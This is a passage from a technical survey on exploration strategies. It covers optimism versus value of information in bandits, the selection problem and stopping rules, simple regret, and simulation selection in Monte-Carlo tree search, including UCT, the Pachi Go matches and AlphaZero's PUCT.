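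*Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) gives the first algorithm proven to match the lower bound on regret up to a constant factor when the actions form an ellipsoid. The algorithm is not optimistic. It first estimates the size of $\theta$, uses this estimate to decide how long to explore, and then commits to the action that looks best. Known regret bounds for optimistic algorithms in this setting are larger by at least a logarithmic factor. Optimism also loses its usual computational advantage, because an optimistic agent has to search over actions and plausible values of $\theta$ together, and no efficient method for this is known.

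For smooth reward functions, optimism can fail because the confidence bounds are too wide. The standard algorithm, GP-UCB, models the rewards as a Gaussian process, in which similar actions tend to have similar rewards, and adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to each estimate. In *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, Xu (2026) constructs a problem in which the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, while the regret of two versions of GP-UCB grows linearly. The problem contains many actions that the agent could ignore with little effect on its regret. These actions still add to the total amount there is to learn, which determines the multiple, so the agent gives every action a larger bonus and spends its time on the unimportant ones.

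Narrower bounds can reduce this kind of over-exploration, although they could not make an agent choose the revealing action. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) obtains such bounds for normally distributed noise by splitting one dataset into statistically independent ones. A direct extension of GP-UCB with these bounds has nearly optimal simple regret. To get nearly optimal cumulative regret, the paper combines it with a procedure that eliminates poor actions in phases.

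## Sampling before one final choice

In every case so far, each trial has earned or lost some reward. In other problems, trials only use up time or money and the reward depends on the single choice that follows them, so the value of information is the only reason to sample. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts the two situations. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, losses during the trial matter because patients who receive the worse treatment suffer. A cosmetics company testing how well several creams moisturise the skin loses nothing extra by testing a poor one, because only the cream it finally sells matters.

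### The selection problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, study this situation in a general form that statisticians call the selection problem. An agent must choose one of several options. It can first make observations at a cost of $c$ each, and it can stop whenever it likes. After $N$ observations it takes the option with the highest expected value $\mu_i$, so its aim is to maximise

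$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\mu_i-cN\big].$$

In another version, the agent has a fixed budget of $n$ observations, and making them doesn't reduce its reward. The usual measure of performance is then simple regret, the reward lost if the final choice isn't the best option.

Tuisov shows that if the agent makes one more observation and then chooses, the observation is worth its knowledge gradient. This value counts once, for the final choice, instead of over many later rounds, and the agent gives up no reward by observing an option that looks poor.

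Suppose the leading option has an estimated mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its only rival has a mean of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Measuring the leader exactly is worth 0.0008, because the leader is unlikely to turn out worse than 0.4. Measuring the rival exactly is worth 0.0064, more than seven times as much. With a margin of two standard deviations, however, the leader's upper confidence bound is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.7, so an optimistic agent measures the leader. In a bandit problem, this preference has some justification, since pulling the rival instead lowers expected reward by 0.2. In the selection problem, measuring the rival has no such disadvantage.

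### Low cumulative regret can mean high simple regret

A rule with low cumulative regret gives some protection against a bad final choice. If the agent picks its final option with probability proportional to how often it has sampled each one, its expected simple regret equals its cumulative regret divided by $n$. For UCB1 this is of order $\ln n/n$.

Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose a sampling rule keeps expected cumulative regret below a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$ for every set of arms that pay 1 or 0. Take any three or more such arms with different success rates, all below 1. Then for at least one ordering of the arms, however the agent makes its final choice,

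$$\mathbb{E}[r_n]\ge\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $r_n$ is the simple regret, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and $D$ depends on the arms. (The ordering matters because a rule that always picks the first arm has no regret when that arm happens to be the best.) For UCB algorithms $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\ln n$, so simple regret can fall no faster than some power of $n$. If the agent samples all $K$ arms equally, the chance that an inferior arm ends with a higher average than the best one is at most about $e^{-\Delta_i^2n/K}$, which falls exponentially.

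This happens because the agent takes too few samples to correct for bad luck. An arm with a success rate of 0.6 fails $m$ times in a row with probability $0.4^m$. A UCB agent samples an arm that looks poor only about $b\ln n$ times, for some constant $b$, and the chance that all of these samples fail is $n^{-0.92b}$. If the agent instead samples all $K$ arms equally, the arm gets $n/K$ samples, and the chance that they all fail is $0.4^{n/K}$. The proof considers runs in which both the best and the worst arm have only failed, so the agent cannot tell them apart.

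This result concerns very large samples. With two arms whose means differ by 0.1 and a budget of a million samples, UCB1 samples the inferior arm about 11,000 times at most. An equal split would make the variance of the estimated difference 23 times smaller. But even with 11,000 samples of the inferior arm, the gap is about 21 standard errors, so both methods typically choose the better arm.

With fewer samples, UCB often has lower simple regret than equal sampling. Bubeck and colleagues simulated problems with 20 arms, averaging over 10,000 runs. Equal sampling could match UCB at very small budgets, up to about 80 samples in one test, but UCB had lower simple regret at moderate budgets. Equal sampling gives each arm only a twentieth of the budget, while a UCB agent soon concentrates on the few best. They never saw equal sampling overtake UCB at larger budgets, because simple regret is usually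 too small for a computer to represent by the time that should happen. The two also have similar guarantees for the least favourable set of arms, of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/n}$ for equal sampling and $\sqrt{K\ln n/n}$ for UCB, and no rule can do better than order $\sqrt{K/n}$.

So the theorem shows that cumulative regret is the wrong target when an agent samples before one final choice. It doesn't show how much the agent gains by targeting the quality of that choice instead, or that equal sampling is a good rule in practice.

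### Is UCB1 an approximate solution?

Hay and colleagues study programs that simulate the consequences of several actions before taking one. They trace the idea of choosing simulations by their value to two 1968 papers, one by James Matheson, who drew on Howard's theory, and one by I. J. Good on computer chess. By 2012 many programs used UCB1 to choose simulations instead, but Hay and colleagues conclude that UCB1 does not approximately solve any version of the selection problem. A bandit trial is a real action with real consequences, whereas the computation a simulation requires usually does not depend on how good the simulated action is.

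As a result, they point out, an agent that follows a bandit rule samples poor-looking options too rarely, as in the example with the leader and its rival, and has no way to decide when to stop. Bandit theory assumes an endless series of trials, so UCB1 always selects another arm to pull, even when nothing the agent could learn would change its choice.

### A problem that no index can solve

Hay and colleagues show that the selection problem has no counterpart to the Gittins index, even when the options are independent.

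In the counterexample, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value $v$. The agent can look at option 1 or option 2 to learn its exact value, and each look subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff.

Suppose $v=-2$. Without looking, the agent takes option 2, which is worth 1 on average. If it looks at option 1, half the time it finds 1.5 and takes that option, and otherwise it takes option 2, so the average rises to 1.25. Looking only at option 2 gains nothing. The agent takes option 2 whatever it sees, because even at 0.25 that option beats option 1's expected value of 0.

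Now suppose $v=1$. Looking at option 1 still gains 0.25. But if the agent looks at option 2 and finds 0.25, it can now choose option 3 instead, so it ends up with either 1.75 or 1. The average is 1.375, a gain of 0.375.

The order also flips when the agent pays for its looks and can make a second one if the first result makes that worthwhile.

| Value of option 3 | First look | Gain from this look alone, before costs | Net gain with the best follow-up |
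|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | option 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| −2 | option 2 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | option 1 | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| 1 | option 2 | 0.375 | 0.2 |

An index would give options 1 and 2 scores that do not depend on $v$. The agent would therefore look at the same option first in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them. An optimist who scores each option by its highest possible value always starts with option 2, since 1.75 is more than 1.5. That choice is right when $v$ is between 0.4 and 1.35. Below 0.4 the agent should start with option 1, and above 1.35 it should take option 3 without looking at anything.

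Changing the width of the confidence bounds could not fix this, as long as each bound depends only on the data about its own option. Learning about option 2 is useful only if the agent has a better option to switch to if the results are poor, and that depends on the other options.

### When to stop

The value of information also tells the agent when to stop. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's expected number of observations satisfies

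$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{c}.$$

An agent would do better to choose at once if it expected to spend more on sampling than perfect information is worth. For arm B in the earlier example, perfect information is worth 0.040, so if each observation costs 0.001, the agent should make no more than 40 observations on average.

The bound applies to the average number of samples, and some runs can be much longer. Suppose one arm succeeds with a known probability of 1/2 and the other with probability 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely beforehand. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures on the second arm, the odds that it is the better one are $2^{s-f}$, so only the difference $s-f$ matters. At a cost of 0.005 per sample, the agent should continue until the difference reaches 2 in either direction. Whenever the counts are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again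 two samples later (Hay and colleagues give 1/3), so no fixed number of samples is always enough. The average is 3.6 samples, compared with the bound of 17.

If the second arm's success rate has a uniform prior and the known arm pays $\lambda$ on average, an optimal agent never takes more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c-3$ samples, where $c$ is the cost of a sample. For $\lambda=0.5$ and $c=0.001$, the limit is 247. It holds because after $n$ samples, one more can raise the expected value of the final choice by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$. Beyond the limit, this bound is less than $c$ for every further sample, whatever the agent sees.

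A common alternative is to stop sampling once the probability of a wrong choice falls below a fixed level. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives such stopping rules with guaranteed error probabilities. Unlike the value of information, these rules ignore the size of the mistake. An agent needs roughly 10,000 times as many samples to tell apart two arms whose averages differ by 0.001 as it does when they differ by 0.1, although a wrong choice loses only a hundredth as much reward. An agent that follows the value of information would soon stop and take either arm.

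### Myopic and blinkered policies

Computing the optimal policy for many arms is usually impractical, so Hay and colleagues consider two approximations. One is the myopic policy, which assumes that the next observation will be the last. It samples the arm with the highest knowledge gradient and stops when no arm's knowledge gradient exceeds the cost of an observation. Whenever the myopic policy continues, the optimal policy would too. But the myopic policy often stops too early because, as with the online knowledge gradient, several observations may be needed to change the choice.

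The blinkered policy values each arm as if the agent could observe that arm any number of times but no other. For each arm, the agent takes the highest mean among the others as a fixed alternative and solves the resulting stopping problem. It then samples the arm with the highest net value and repeats the calculation using the result. Unlike a Gittins index, an arm's value can change when the other arms change, because it depends on the highest mean among them.

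Myopic and blinkered agents behave differently in the earlier example of an arm that the knowledge gradient never tries. A myopic agent stops sampling immediately, while a blinkered agent takes into account that two successes in a row would justify switching. The earlier plan of trying for two successes gains 0.016 and uses 1.35 samples on average, so it is worthwhile whenever a sample costs less than 0.012.

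The blinkered policy can also undervalue a look. In the counterexample with $v=-2$, it gives a first look at option 2 a net value of −0.2, but the true net value is 0.0125. The policy ignores the fact that a bad result for option 2 makes a look at option 1 worthwhile.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, measured how far these approximations score below the optimal policy. They computed the optimal policy for two to five arms with rewards of 1 or 0, uniform priors, at most 24 samples and costs between 0.0001 and 0.1 per sample. A policy's score is the average reward of its final choice minus the cost of sampling.

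| Policy | Average net reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Always sampling up to the limit | 0.20 |

Never stopping early is by far the worst policy. At a cost of 0.1, 24 samples cost 2.4, more than any arm can pay.

The learned mixture is Callaway and colleagues' own method. It uses the fact that the value of a sample, before subtracting later costs, lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to compute. The agent scores a sample by a weighted average of such quantities minus a multiple of the cost, and learns the weights by trial and error. In a simpler problem with one uncertain quantity, they regressed the exact value on these terms. At a cost of 0.001, the weights were 0.76 on perfect information and 0.46 on the myopic value; at 0.1, they were 0 and 1. When the cost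 is low, it is reasonable to assume that the agent will learn nearly everything, because many more samples will follow, whereas at a high cost the next sample is probably the last.

All these calculations take time that the agent could spend on sampling. This matters little if each observation is slow. Callaway and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency manager who uses weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Choosing the next city to simulate took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while they assumed that a simulation would take between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

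### Tests with 25 arms

Hay and colleagues compared the policies on 25 arms with rewards of 1 or 0 and success rates drawn from a uniform distribution. When each sample had a cost, the blinkered policy had clearly lower regret, including the cost of sampling, than the others. The myopic policy stopped improving as the cost per sample fell, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even when given a good stopping rule, so the way it chose which arms to sample also contributed to its higher regret.

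In a second test the agent had a fixed budget of 200 to 2,000 samples and no prior. Hay and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to limit what the remaining $N$ samples could be worth if they all went to one arm. For an arm $i$ with average $\bar{x}_i$ after $n_i$ samples, when the leader's average is $\bar{x}_\alpha$, the limit is

$$\frac{2N(1-\bar{x}_\alpha)}{n_i}\,\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar{x}_\alpha-\bar{x}_i)^2n_i\big).$$

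The leader's limit is similar, but uses the runner-up's average in place of $1-\bar{x}_\alpha$ and the leader's sample count in place of $n_i$. The agent samples the arm with the highest limit. This rule is also optimistic, but its upper limit is on the value of a sample instead of the reward of an arm.

The two kinds of optimism lead to very different allocations. Suppose the leader has an average of 0.6 after 1,000 samples and its rival 0.5 after 300. Their UCB1 scores are 0.720 and 0.719, so a UCB1 agent samples the leader again. But the limit on the value of sampling is about 39,000 times higher for the rival, because after so many samples the leader's average is very unlikely to fall below 0.5. Over 10,000 trials, UCB1 did considerably worse at every budget than two rules based on this kind of limit. The comparison used the standard UCB1 bonus and did not test one tuned for simple regret.

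### Retuning the bonus

Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, changed the bonus to suit the new objective. They replaced the logarithm in UCB1 with a square root, which gives

$$\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{n_i}}.$$

The constant $c$, which is 2 in UCB1, now sets the size of the bonus. Because the new bonus grows faster, the agent samples inferior arms more often. With two arms whose means differ by 0.1, a million samples and $c=2$, the inferior arm gets about 2,500 samples under the logarithmic bonus and about 93,000 under the new one, if the sample averages match the true means. Tolpin and Shimony prove that, with high probability and for large enough $n$, simple regret is at most of order $e^{-c\sqrt{n}/2}$. This falls faster than any power of $n$, but more slowly than the exponential rate of equal sampling.

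They also tried a rule with no bonus, which samples the current leader half the time and otherwise picks one of the other arms at random. For 32 arms, their bound implies that this rule needs about a third fewer samples than uniform random sampling to reach the same simple regret. In 10,000 random problems with 32 arms, both new rules had lower simple regret than ordinary UCB at every budget tested. The square-root rule did better than the other new rule when there were many samples.

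An optimistic rule can therefore do much better once it is adapted to the objective, but the new bonus is hard to justify as optimism. With 10,000 samples in total and 200 of one arm, the logarithmic bonus is 0.30 and the square-root bonus is 1, the whole range of possible rewards. With a bonus that large, the score is no longer a plausible value for the arm. The bonus does spread the samples more evenly across the arms, and the success of the half-and-half rule suggests that much of the benefit comes from this.

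One can go further and make the quantity under the root proportional to the budget. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos propose such a "highly exploring" UCB policy in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, and its simple regret falls exponentially at nearly the best possible rate. However, the constant is hard to choose. With a bonus of $\sqrt{a/n_i}$, an arm with gap $\Delta_i$ gets roughly $a/\Delta_i^2$ samples. For the total to fit the budget $n$, $a$ must be about $n/H$, where $H=\sum_i1/\Delta_i^2$ measures the difficulty of the problem. The agent would therefore have to know the gaps in advance to set the right bonus. With two inferior arms, $H$ is 125 if the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, but 10,025 if the smaller gap is 0.01 instead.

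Audibert and colleagues' other algorithm, successive rejects, avoids this problem. It divides the budget into $K-1$ phases and drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of each. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports, its simple regret is of order $\exp(-bn/(H\ln K))$ for a constant $b$, and it has no parameter to tune.

No rule can be the best for every set of arms. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, compares adaptive algorithms with an oracle that knows the arms' averages and fixes the best sampling proportions in advance. With three or more arms, every algorithm reduces error more slowly than the oracle on some problem. The proof uses a family of problems that require heavy sampling of different arms, so an allocation that suits one problem gives too few samples to an important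 arm in another. For normal rewards with variance 1, the oracle's rate of error reduction in the worst case is higher by a factor of at least 1.17 with three arms and about 2.4 with 25.

With a prior, the agent needs to do well only on average over the problems it expects. Zhu and Qiu (2024) argue in *UCB Exploration for Fixed-Budget Bayesian Best Arm Identification* that in many such problems the dependence on an unknown difficulty is an artefact. Their UCB algorithm learns the prior from the data, and they prove that its simple regret is at most of order $\sqrt{K/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

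### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation applies the same ideas to a continuous range of options, such as the settings of a machine. Each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, and the aim is to find the best setting by the end. GP-UCB is one way to choose the next setting to try. Expected improvement instead scores a setting by the average amount by which it would beat the best value found so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

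Suppose the best value so far is 1. Setting X has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and setting Y has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected improvement is 0.008 for X and 0.020 for Y, so choosing the setting with the highest expected improvement means sampling Y. GP-UCB also chooses Y if its multiple of the standard deviation is above 1.33, and X if it is below. Expected improvement needs no such multiple, because it accounts for both the chance of an improvement and its size.

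Expected improvement is the value of one more observation when there is no noise and the agent's final choice must be a setting it has evaluated. The knowledge gradient requires neither condition. It also includes the value of what the agent learns about neighbouring settings, so it can favour evaluating a setting that is certainly not the best, which expected improvement and GP-UCB cannot do.

GP-UCB remains competitive in theory, as Takeno and colleagues' bound on its simple regret shows. Simple and cumulative regret also conflict less over a continuous range of options than the result for a few arms suggests. Bubeck and colleagues prove that an agent can drive simple regret to zero for a whole family of problems exactly when it can drive average cumulative regret to zero. The agent can turn a method for reducing simple regret into one for reducing average cumulative regret by exploring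 only in occasional rounds and playing the currently recommended option for longer and longer stretches between them.

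## Choosing simulations in game-tree search

A program that plays Go or chess faces the selection problem at every turn. It simulates many continuations of the game, which takes only computing time, and then plays one move. A simulation's value of computation is the value of the information it gives about which move to play. Yet UCT, the best-known method for choosing simulations, uses UCB1, a rule for bandit problems.

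### The four steps of a simulation

Monte-Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one, the root. Each simulation has four steps:

- Selection: the program starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position with an untried move.
- Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
- Rollout: it plays on from there with a fast, often random, policy.
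- Backup: it adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

When the time is up, the program plays the root move with the highest average result.

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treat every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem. The arms are the available moves, and each simulation's result is the reward for every move on its path. At each position $s$, UCT selects the move $a$ with the highest value of

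$$\hat Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations through that move, $N(s,a)$ is their number and $N(s)$ is the number through the position. With $c=1$ this is UCB1.

Consider a one-player game in which a win counts 1 and a loss 0. The player can start with A or B, and can follow B with B1 or B2. After 20 simulations the record is:

| Move | Simulations | Wins | Average | Bonus | UCT score |
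|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| B1, after B | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| B2, after B | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

UCT selects B and then B1, adds a new position below B1, and runs a rollout from there. If the rollout ends in a win, B1's average rises to 5/7 and B's to 5/9.

Selective search saves a larger share of the work in deeper trees. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that a program that can ignore half the moves at every level of a tree of depth $D$ does only $1/2^D$ of the work, or 1/256 for eight levels.

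A tree also breaks UCB1's assumption that each arm has a fixed average. The average for B mixes good results from B1 with bad ones from B2, and it drifts upwards as the program learns to prefer B1. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that UCT still works if the bonus is large enough to cover the drift. For rewards between 0 and 1 and games of $D$ moves, they multiply the bonus by $D$. The error in the root's estimated value is then of order $\ln n/n$ after $n$ simulations, and the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero at a polynomial rate in $n$.

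In their experiments with random game trees, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible games. Alpha-beta search, the classical method, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, scaled the same way. They also tested a sailing problem, in which a boat must find the fastest route across a lake while the wind changes. On grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, UCT needed far fewer samples than two competing planners to reach the same accuracy.

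### From the value of computation to UCT

Tuisov derives UCT from the value of computation through a series of approximations. An ideal program would choose simulations by this value, which is the expected improvement in the final move from running a simulation and then spending the rest of the budget optimally. Computing it is generally as hard as the original search problem.

The one-step value at the root assumes that the program will move straight after the next simulation. If $m_a$ is the estimated value of root move $a$ now and $m_a'$ its estimate after the simulation, the one-step value is

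$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a m_a'\big]-\max_a m_a.$$

This is the knowledge gradient for root moves. It leaves out the simulations that become possible later, even though adding a position to the tree may be useful mainly because the program can then explore the moves below it.

The next approximation considers how a simulation would affect the choice of move at the current position, rather than at the root, and does this at every position on the way down. The program no longer has to work out how a result deep in the tree would affect the root, but it also ignores the gaps between root moves and whether a local change would affect the choice at the root. Suppose the leading root move is worth 0.8, and another root move, C, allows two follow-ups worth about 0.30 and 0.28. Finding out which follow-up is better would improve the plan after C, but the program would still not play C.

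An upper confidence bound then takes the place of the expected local improvement. Tuisov uses Hoeffding's inequality and allows an error probability of $N(s)^{-\kappa}$, which gives the bound

$$\hat Q(s,a)+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\ln N(s)}{2N(s,a)}}.$$

Setting $\kappa=4$ gives the bonus in UCB1. The bound does not account for how much a better move would gain. It also treats the results of different moves as unrelated, although moves that lead to similar positions usually have similar values. Applying the bound at every level of the tree until the program reaches a leaf gives UCT.

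Tuisov claims only that UCT's bonus is a convenient stand-in for the chance that a little-tried move is better than it looks, not that UCT maximises the value of computation. The derivation shows what each approximation leaves out but does not measure the resulting loss. Measuring the loss requires comparing UCT with rules that restore some of the missing parts.

### Why a single simulation often seems worthless

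A program cannot use the one-step value instead, because in trees it is often zero. In the small example, A's average is 7/12 and B's is 4/8. One more win for B would raise its average to 5/9, still below 7/12, and one more loss for A would lower its average to 7/13, still above B's 4/8. No single result can change the choice, so the one-step value is zero, and a program that relied on it would stop simulating and play A.

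If we treat A and B as arms with uniform priors, one simulation of B is worth nothing, but two are worth 0.003 together because two wins in a row would put B ahead.

The problem gets worse as the counts grow. If the leader averages 0.55 and its rival averages 0.50 after 3,000 simulations, the rival would need 334 consecutive wins to catch up. Tolpin and Shimony explain that zero values are frequent because a game's payoff is bounded, so one result can move an average only slightly. The bonus in UCT avoids this problem, as confidence bounds do for bandits.

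### Static and dynamic values

Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, look for a value of computation that takes later choices into account. In their example, one room contains two boxes and another contains five, and each box holds an unknown amount of money drawn from the same distribution. A person chooses a room and keeps the money from one of its boxes. The rooms are equally good if the person must pick a box without looking inside, but the room with five boxes is better if the person can look into every box after entering. For amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100, either room is worth 50 on average without looking. With looking, the smaller room is worth 67 and the larger one 83.

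The static value of a move is the highest expected value that the agent can reach if it learns nothing more before it makes its next few moves. The dynamic value is the expectation of the highest value if the agent will know the true values before it chooses among them. With any finite amount of further computation, the move's value lies between the two.

The dynamic value resembles an optimistic estimate, but it adds a bonus for uncertainty only where the agent will have a choice to make. Suppose move A leads to a position worth exactly 0.60, while B leads to a choice between two positions, each with an estimated value of 0.55 and an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. B has a static value of 0.55 and a dynamic value of 0.606, so it ranks above A on dynamic value. If B led to only one of these positions, its dynamic value would be 0.55, however uncertain that position's value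 was. An upper confidence bound would add a bonus in both cases.

Sezener and Dayan define the value of a computation as the expected rise in the highest static or dynamic value at the root. Under earlier definitions, a computation had value only if it might change the first move. Under the new definition with static values, it also has value if it might improve later moves in the plan. They prove that an agent using either of their definitions will find the best move if it can compute for long enough, whereas an agent using the earlier definition with static values may never find it.

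They tested the approach in binary trees with 128 noisy end points and a budget of at most 128 samples. At each step, the agent went in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and in the other direction otherwise. Their agent used static values for the top four levels and UCT below. When the rewards at the end points were correlated, it had lower regret than all the other methods, partly because only it used the correlations. When the rewards were uncorrelated, it did no better than Bayes-UCT, which applies a confidence bound to posterior estimates, and both did better than ordinary UCT. Much of UCT's disadvantage here may therefore come from how it estimates values and uncertainty, since a confidence bound with better estimates did as well as their agent.

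The other test was peg solitaire on a 4 by 4 board with nine pegs. The static version removed the most pegs when the budget was small. With large budgets, the dynamic version matched Thompson sampling and beat the rest. One would expect this pattern, since an agent with a large budget will learn much more before its later moves.

These values can be slow to compute. The dynamic value requires the expected maximum of many uncertain quantities, which Sezener and Dayan replace with an upper bound. They could use the dynamic value only where moves have deterministic outcomes. They conclude that their method may be worthwhile only when each simulation is slow.

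### Different rules at the root and below it

Tolpin and Shimony propose a compromise that takes less computation. Their programs choose the first move of each simulation by a rule suited to simple regret, or by a rough estimate of the value of information, and use UCT for all later moves.

Positions below the root have a different purpose. The program is not about to choose a move there. It needs an accurate estimate of what the position is worth, and it uses the average result of the simulations that pass through it. If the best move there is worth $\mu^*$ and the moves have fixed averages, then after $n$ simulations with cumulative regret $R_n$,

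$$\mathbb{E}[\bar X_n]=\mu^*-\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_n]}{n}.$$

The expected error in the estimate equals the regret per simulation, so a rule with low cumulative regret also gives an accurate average. Suppose a position offers two moves, worth 0.8 and 0.2. If the sample averages match these values, UCB1 gives about 27 of 1,000 simulations to the worse move, and the position's average is 0.78. The square-root bonus that Tolpin and Shimony recommend at the root gives the worse move 85 simulations, which lowers the average to 0.75. Equal sampling would give an average of 0.5.

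This argument supports UCT below the root only as a reasonable choice, not an optimal one. Tolpin and Shimony expect an optimal rule to treat the leading move differently from its rivals, because learning that the leader is even better than it seemed doesn't help. The argument also depends on using averages, because a program that used the value of the best move instead would have no reason to avoid sampling bad moves.

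Tolpin and Shimony built random trees in which each root move leads to two end positions whose average rewards add up to 1. Equal sampling therefore values every root move at 0.5 and cannot tell them apart. With 16 or 64 root moves, replacing UCB1 at the root with the square-root bonus lowered simple regret except when there were few simulations. The advantage grew with the number of root moves. The half-and-half rule, which samples the leader half the time, also did well.

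They then tried a rule based on the value of information in trees with 32 root moves. For a move $i$ with average $\bar x_i$ after $n_i$ simulations, when the leader's average is $\bar x_\alpha$, their estimate is

$$\frac{1-\bar x_\alpha}{n_i+1}\,e^{-2(\bar x_\alpha-\bar x_i)^2n_i}.$$

The numerator is the most that switching to $i$ could gain, and the exponential is a rough limit on the chance that $i$ is better. Dividing by the number of simulations accounts for the fact that each new result changes the average less as simulations accumulate. This rule had lower regret than UCT and the other two rules.

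In the sailing problem, the square-root rule at the root always beat plain UCT, and the half-and-half rule beat it for all but a narrow range of exploration constants. Both rules were less sensitive to the constant than UCT, and the differences grew with the size of the lake. UCT has to use the same constant at the root and below it, although the root needs more exploration.

In *Doing Better Than UCT*, Tolpin and Shimony (2014) tested how much of the gain comes from exploring more at the root. They kept the logarithmic bonus everywhere but gave the root its own constant. This version behaved much like the one with the square-root bonus, although the latter had lower regret when there were many simulations. A confidence bound can therefore get much of the benefit if the designer tunes its constant separately for the root. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, are more critical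 of UCT and argue that it is unlikely to be the best fit for an agent that plans its next decision by tree search.

### The Go matches

Hay, Tolpin, Shimony and colleagues tested the idea in 9 by 9 Go. They modified the UCT engine of Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose the first move of each simulation using an upper bound on the value of information. They played 1,000 games against the original engine at each setting, from 5,000 to 15,000 simulations per move. At 10,000 simulations per move, the modified version won 64 per cent of the games. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the advantage.

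Part of the difference came from stopping early. The value-based version stopped simulating when no root move had an estimated value of information above $10^{-6}$ per simulation, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. Suppose the leading move has an average of 0.6 after 5,000 simulations and its only rival has an average of 0.5. After 500 simulations of the rival, the upper bound on the value of simulating it again is $1.7\times10^{-6}$, so the program continues. After 600, the bound is $0.4\times10^{-6}$, so the program stops simulating and plays the leading move.

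The threshold represents the value of one extra simulation at a later turn. Saving simulations matters most at intermediate budgets. When the budget is too small, stopping early leads to badly chosen moves, and when it is very large, a few more simulations at a later turn add little.

The original engine could also carry over unused simulations, but it used its own stopping rule. The 64 per cent therefore reflects the combined effect of choosing different simulations and stopping at different times. Hay and colleagues also chose the threshold using matches against the same opponent, which may inflate the result slightly.

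A separate test in *VOI-aware MCTS* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) gives some evidence about the choice of simulations alone. Both versions used the same average number of simulations per move, and the value-based version still won more often at most budgets.

Pachi also reuses simulations from earlier turns, which favours UCT. A simulation that doesn't affect the present move may still help with a later one, but the value-based rule counts only the present move. When Hay and colleagues switched off this reuse in both versions, the value-based version won even more often, though they consider that comparison somewhat unfair to Pachi.

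### AlphaZero's bonus

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, replaces random rollouts with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives every move a prior probability, its prediction of how likely the move is to be the best. As Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, describe it, the search selects the move with the highest value of

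$$q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n_a},$$

where $q(a)$ is the average value found for move $a$, $\pi(a)$ is its prior probability, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it and $N$ is the number of visits to the position. Researchers call this rule PUCT.

The prior strongly affects how the search divides its simulations. With $c=1$ and 800 visits, the bonus of a move whose average is 0.1 below the leader's falls to 0.1 after about 84 simulations if its prior is 0.3, and after about two if its prior is 0.01. The UCB1 bonus would take more than 1,300 simulations to fall that far, regardless of the prior. In a game with hundreds of legal moves, UCB1 would use most of a small simulation budget on moves that a good player would never consider.

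PUCT takes into account how likely a move is to matter, which is part of the value of information and missing from a count-based bonus. But its bonus is not a confidence margin, because a move with a high prior gets a large bonus even if its value is already clear. An untried move starts with a value of zero, the lowest possible, so its score comes entirely from the prior-weighted bonus. Unlike UCB1, which tries every arm at least once, PUCT may never try a move that the network underrates.

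This matters because AlphaZero learns from its own searches, by training its network to predict how often the search tried each root move. Training makes progress only if the search chooses better moves, on average, than the network would alone. Danihelka and colleagues show how the search can fail to do this with few simulations. Suppose three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A move drawn from these probabilities is worth 0.2 on average. With two simulations and no added noise, PUCT tries only the first two moves, so the search chooses a move worth 0.

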